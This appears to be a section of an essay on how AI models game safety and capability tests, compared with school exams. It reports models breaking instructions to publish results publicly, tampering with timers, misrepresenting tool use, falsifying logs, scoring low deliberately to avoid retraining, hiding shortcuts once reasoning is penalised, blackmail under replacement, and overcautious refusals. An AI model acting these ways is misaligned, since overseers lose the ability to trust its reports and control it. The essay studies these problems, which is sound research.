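OpenAI now does something similar with ChatGPT. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes its method, Deployment Simulation. The company takes a real conversation with an existing model, removes the model's last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies as a forecast, which it can compare with real use after the release. It tried this before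 releasing GPT-5.4. Its studies covered about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models.

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports the results of two checks on whether replays look like tests. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work, and also searched the model's chains of thought for metagaming and remarks about alignment tests.

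| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Tests for covert misbehaviour | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 29.06% |

The model mostly recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Replays avoid this because real users wrote the requests. However, OpenAI got these figures by having GPT-5.2 replay GPT-5.2's own conversations. In actual use, the new model sees earlier replies by a different model and might notice that it would have written them differently.

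In a harder trial with two different models, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue programming sessions that its employees had started with GPT-5.4. Another model simulated the tools' responses, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. GPT-5.4 then compared the real and simulated versions of a session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulating model had access to the original session, the project's code, records of past tool responses and read-only connections to other services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about chance. GPT-5.4 is the older model, though, and a stronger one might still see a difference.

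The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, because many of the rates had barely changed. The method was more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

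The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers mostly blame differences between the simulated and real environments. But they also found that an automated audit of replays would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

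Replays can't replace tests of rare dangers. If a disaster occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. Only the developer has recent private conversations to replay. Replaying WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data.

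### Tests built from real failures

Testers can also make new tests from failures that occur during use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it took unwanted actions that existing tests had not predicted. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

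Koretz and Béguin similarly advise exam boards to study test-preparation books before writing audit items, because the books are evidence of what has already gone wrong. Truong and colleagues also recommend using past failures to correct tests, since each failure can reveal a gap.

OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, and it changed several things at once. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that can pause the work. In a replay of a few situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The replay is good evidence for the monitor but provides little evidence about the new tests. Those tests will become less informative as developers train models to pass them, so testers will need to keep adding new failures. Testers can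 build a test from a failure only after it has happened, which is a poor way to learn about the most serious dangers.

### Penalising the visible signs

Penalising a model whenever its chain of thought reveals something bad risks teaching it to hide the evidence without behaving any better. Jacob and Levitt detected cheating teachers in Chicago partly by finding the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets. If the city had fined teachers for such runs, a careful cheat could have altered different answers on each sheet, leaving fewer suspicious patterns but just as much cheating.

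Google described an accidental experiment of this kind in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, developers mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by the model's reasoning would have thought it far more successful than it was. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

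Training a model not to mention tests carries the same risk, because the model may stop mentioning them but still recognise them and act accordingly. Steering avoids that risk, although it may change more than the tester intends.

### Can a good enough test solve the problem?

Some people argue that teaching to a test is harmless if the test covers what matters. *goodhart as epistemologist* says that "teaching to the test" ought to be called "not testing for the outcomes you want". Its example of a good target is the number of smallpox infections, an excellent measure of progress against the disease. The essay concedes that people can still game a system with the right target.

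Koretz quotes a practical version of the argument from the economist Eric Hanushek. In 2009, Hanushek suggested that schools build a large bank of questions covering all the relevant material and give each pupil a random selection. Schools could even publish the whole bank, because preparing for the test would then mean learning the subject. In the vocabulary example, the publisher would announce all 20,000 words and draw 40 at random for each applicant, who could prepare only by learning a lot of words.

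Mathematics is harder to list than a vocabulary. Koretz points out that the official standards, which schools might use as the list, are narrower than what people want to know. An employer near Washington, DC, may hire people from Virginia, Maryland and the city itself, and will expect the same mathematics from all of them, even though the three used to have different standards.

Test questions can also cover much less than the standard suggests. Massachusetts tested tenth-graders on the volume of a box by giving them the formula and asking about full boxes. In Singapore, sixth-graders had to know the formula and use it to compare partly filled containers of different sizes. The Singapore questions are the better test, and teaching to them would do less harm. But if every exam used partly filled containers, teachers could drill students on those too.

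Publishing a whole question bank is much riskier with AI models. It works for pupils because memorising thousands of questions is harder than learning the subject, but memorising may be easier for a model. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could recite most of two benchmarks. A bank for models would have to stay secret or produce new questions indefinitely.

Even a measure of exactly the right outcome doesn't show how the model achieved it. OpenAI's long-running model took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement that other entrants then used to set new records. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules instead, got past the restrictions on outside access and published the results on a public website. The contest measured training speed well,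 and no improvement to that measure would have revealed that the model had disobeyed its instructions and bypassed the restrictions.

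## Where does the comparison with pupils and teachers mislead?

The comparison with schools is least reliable for explaining why a model games a test. A pupil who looks up the answers usually knows that this is cheating, but training can produce the same behaviour in a model with no hidden aim. The comparison can also make models seem harder to study than they are, because researchers can copy a model, retrain the copy and examine its internal state. Finally, it blurs the difference between tests of ability and tests of honesty. A model that recognises a test of ability may simply do its best, but the result of an honesty test is hard to trust if the model knows it is being tested.

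### One company in several roles

In most schools, the teacher prepares the pupils for an exam that somebody else writes. An AI developer may choose the training data, run the training, write the test and publish the score. Phelps thinks exam scores stay trustworthy when outsiders run the exams and change the questions, but many results that developers announce involve no outsider. Independent testers exist, but they depend on the developer for access. AISI, for example, could not see GPT-5's chain of thought.

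Both the developer and the model can adapt to a test, so even an honest developer can end up with an inflated score. In Chicago, a member of staff had to decide to change the answer sheets. METR thinks reinforcement learning had rewarded tricks similar to o3's tampering with a timer, so nobody at OpenAI had to decide that the model should do it. Rules against misconduct would therefore be less effective in AI development than in schools. But if training with a faulty grader has given a model bad habits, developers can fix the grader and train again from an earlier version of the model, which teachers can't do with pupils.

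### What effort costs a model

People cut corners because work is tiring and nobody can fully observe how hard they try. Economists call this moral hazard. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) discusses whether AI has a similar problem and notes that an AI system can go wrong even while doing "its best", partly because people struggle to communicate all their goals to it.

A model that never tires might seem to fall outside the economists' multitask model. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that it still applies, because computation is limited even if effort is painless. Their agent divides a fixed budget of computation among several qualities of its work, only some of which the evaluation covers. Let *w* be the true value of a quality, *r* the reward for it, and λ, between 0 and 1, the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent instead of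 the developer's real aim. The agent then acts as if the quality were worth

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)*w* if it does not.

Suppose an agent divides its computation between two equally valuable qualities, each of which grows with the square root of the computation used on it. The evaluation rewards only the first quality, at its full value. The agent gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to the total value of both qualities. An even split would maximize total value. If λ is 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its computation into the first quality, and total value is about 5% below the maximum. If λ is 0.9, it puts in 99%, and total value is about 23% below the maximum. More computation improves both qualities but doesn't change the split.

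This result holds only if the qualities compete for computation. They plausibly do in a long programming job, where an agent can use computation either to write more code or to check what it has written. But competition doesn't explain flattery well, which is one of Wang and Huang's examples, because correcting a user's mistake takes about as much computation as agreeing with it.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and each pair that interacts adds at least one possible failure. A developer who only doubles the number of checks will cover a smaller share of these failures, although that matters less if most of the new pairs are unimportant.

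A pupil can compare the effort of studying and cheating before doing either, but reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model has already tried. The strategies a model tries first can therefore affect what it learns (*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*).

*Physics of RL*, a mathematical sketch without experiments on real models, describes two ways a model could earn reward: reasoning about the grader, or using a skill specific to the task. Training favours one or the other depending on how often the model starts out using each, how well each works, how quickly each improves and how far the improvement carries over to other tasks. The simulations assumed that reasoning about the grader gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the specific skills. Under those assumptions, training became more likely to favour it as the tasks became more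 varied.

If this is right, one lesson from schools could backfire. Setting unfamiliar questions stops teachers from raising scores by drilling familiar ones, but training a model on many kinds of task may favour the one trick that works on all of them. A reader of the essay objected that the calculation ignores any extra work needed to reason about the grader. If there is extra work and the model still needs the specific skill, training should favour the skill alone. A penalty for long chains of thought would discourage that extra work, but the essay deliberately leaves such penalties out.

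Models can also behave as if they disliked effort. *Model Incrimination*, a study of why models do suspicious things, concludes that the model Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends to choose actions that take less effort. The economists' assumption may therefore fit some models fairly well, even though they don't get tired.

### Gaming a test without a hidden goal

A model could learn to game tests just by reading about graders and then being rewarded for correct guesses about them, even if it didn't want reward to begin with. Orne's volunteers also guessed what was expected of them, but they apparently wanted to help, which isn't necessary for a model to learn this behavior.

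Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivation" in a similarly modest sense, to mean a pattern inside the model that favours actions expected to bring about some result. A model can have such a motivation without having a coherent long-term goal.

A habit of guessing should fade where nothing suggests a grader, whereas a hidden goal would remain. Metagaming was very rare in OpenAI's samples of ordinary use, which fits a habit. But this doesn't rule out a hidden goal, because the samples show only what the models wrote down, and a model with a hidden goal might have no occasion to pursue it in an ordinary chat.

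The two explanations differ on why o3 sometimes scored low on purpose on an arithmetic test. According to a file in the test environment, a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would lose its knowledge of arithmetic. Schoen and colleagues concluded that o3 was at least partly avoiding these consequences, and that following instructions and pleasing an imagined grader did not fully explain the low scores. When they replaced the consequences with unrelated ones, o3 stopped underperforming.

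Other researchers suspect that o3 misread what the user wanted. The usual prompt began by saying the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, which could make a low score look like the helpful choice. The researchers twice rewrote the scenario to make the user's wishes clearer, and the low scores largely disappeared each time. Schoen replied that o3 had also underperformed with other opening lines, and that enough added instructions will suppress the behaviour whatever its cause. The critics accept that o3 may have been avoiding the consequences to some extent, which is all that Schoen claims. They would like the consequences varied again with every mention of deployment removed from the prompt.

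A low score misleads the tester whether the model was confused or evasive, but the remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions should fix confusion, but they would be much less reliable against a model that was trying to avoid being retrained.

### The warning from ape language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn against reading intent into this kind of behaviour. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were thrilled when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim also produced long strings of signs that mostly repeated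 a request for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, think research on scheming relies too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions. In one well-known study of sandbagging, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, which shows that models follow instructions. In other studies, a model must choose between two conflicting goals, one of them sinister, such as avoiding shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario, such as choosing which of two desserts to recommend. If the model's choices vary just as much there, the original result is little evidence of a wish to survive.

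Some critics also object to the claim that models "know" when someone is testing them. Needham's team had shown that models could sort other conversations into tests and real use, which is different from recognising their own situation. That criticism of the 2025 experiment was fair, but Claude Opus 4.6 has since identified a benchmark while taking it.

Researchers whose work had been criticized replied in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Aengus Lynch, who led Anthropic's study of blackmail, said the team had deliberately closed off the model's other options to show what the risk looks like, but that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained of being grouped with weaker work even though Summerfield and colleagues had praised his study's control condition. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the blackmail study, wants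 better experimental design but thinks AI changes so fast that researchers will also still need quicker, rougher work.

Lynch's defence holds if the claim is about what a model can do under pressure. But it doesn't help estimate how often a model would blackmail people in ordinary use, which is what Summerfield and colleagues care about. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, goes further and says that scheming requires intent, so a model that needs this much pressure may not be scheming.

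Intent may be impossible to establish for current models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that separating strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals that the evidence may not settle, even in principle. An experiment with Kimi K2 Thinking illustrates the difficulty. The model read a file containing the secret number it was supposed to work out. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when the question came as a continuation of its own run, but never when it was shown the same run as an outside observer.

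Testers can still prepare for the behaviour without establishing a motive. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) notes that training a model to stop one behaviour can produce another that looks strategic even if it was not deliberate. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that deceptive behaviour can do practical harm whether or not anyone has shown that it was intended.

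### What copies of a model can reveal

Researchers can train two identical copies of a model to believe opposite things about its grader, which no school can do with a pupil and an examiner. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with partly trained versions of o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards guide its behaviour. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves exactly like one that shares its developers' aims whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

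The researchers separated the two by retraining copies on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described what each party favoured but never how AI models behaved, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task and had it promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, though it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

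| Share of runs with a broken promise | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| o3 early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| o3 late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version also responded more strongly in a second test, which involved falsifying a log. This is much better evidence about motive than a remark in a chain of thought, because the researchers changed the belief and measured the effect on behaviour. However, these versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the released model may differ. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

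Researchers can often learn a lot about a model with less effort by rerunning it on an edited prompt. Anthropic has an automated system that investigates odd behaviour this way. It relies on the measured effect of each edit because its written explanations may be partly wrong. Koretz's team had only an indirect way to check whether low effort by the pupils explained their poor results on Test C. If the pupils had been models, the team could have reset them and given them the same test again with different instructions.

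Access has limits, though. Donnelly and colleagues found that activations are hard to interpret, and outsiders often can't retrain a company's model. A bad habit also spreads further in a model than in a pupil, because every copy that people use has it.

### Tests of ability and tests of conduct

A model that recognises a capability test might try its hardest, like the cashiers in their timed trial, and the tester would get the intended measurement. But recognition can ruin a propensity test, because that test is meant to show how the model behaves every day.

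The two also differ in what counts as a good result. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats more of a capability as always better, whereas a propensity may have an ideal range. A model with too little caution will help with dangerous requests, and one with too much will refuse harmless ones. A model trying to look good on a test of caution therefore has to guess which mistake the tester is worried about. OpenAI's six models may have guessed wrongly when they ignored genuine warnings.

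This distinction helps to sort the earlier findings.

| Finding | Kind of test | Does recognising the test matter? |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE reciting benchmark answers | Capability | Little, because the fault lies in what the model has memorised |
| Claude Opus 4.6 identifying BrowseComp | Capability | Yes, because the model could then look for the answers |
| Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Capability | Yes, if a low score brings some advantage |
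| GPT-4's flattering answers about its personality | Propensity | Yes, because the answers changed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 cheating less after a mention of a benchmark | Propensity | Yes, if recognition itself caused the drop |

METR meant its time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol to measure ability, but the result depended heavily on the model's tendency to cheat. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* argues that many propensity tests have the opposite problem. They also measure ability, so a model may seem well behaved only because it could not carry out the bad action.

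Passing an alignment test is especially weak evidence when the model can recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may score as well as one that is reliably honest. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be honest in general or honest only where it expects a grader to reward honesty. If the first kind of model passes the test 98% of the time and the second kind 95%, a pass raises the chance that the new model is honest in general from 50% to just under 51%. If the second kind could not recognise the test and passed only 40% of the time, a pass would raise the chance to 71%.

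Alarming results can also be weak evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found more studies of strategic deception than of any other property it assessed, and most of those studies reported finding it. But the paper rated the evidence only "weakly plausible", mainly because in most of the studies researchers had told the models to pursue a deceptive goal or had strongly guided them towards one.
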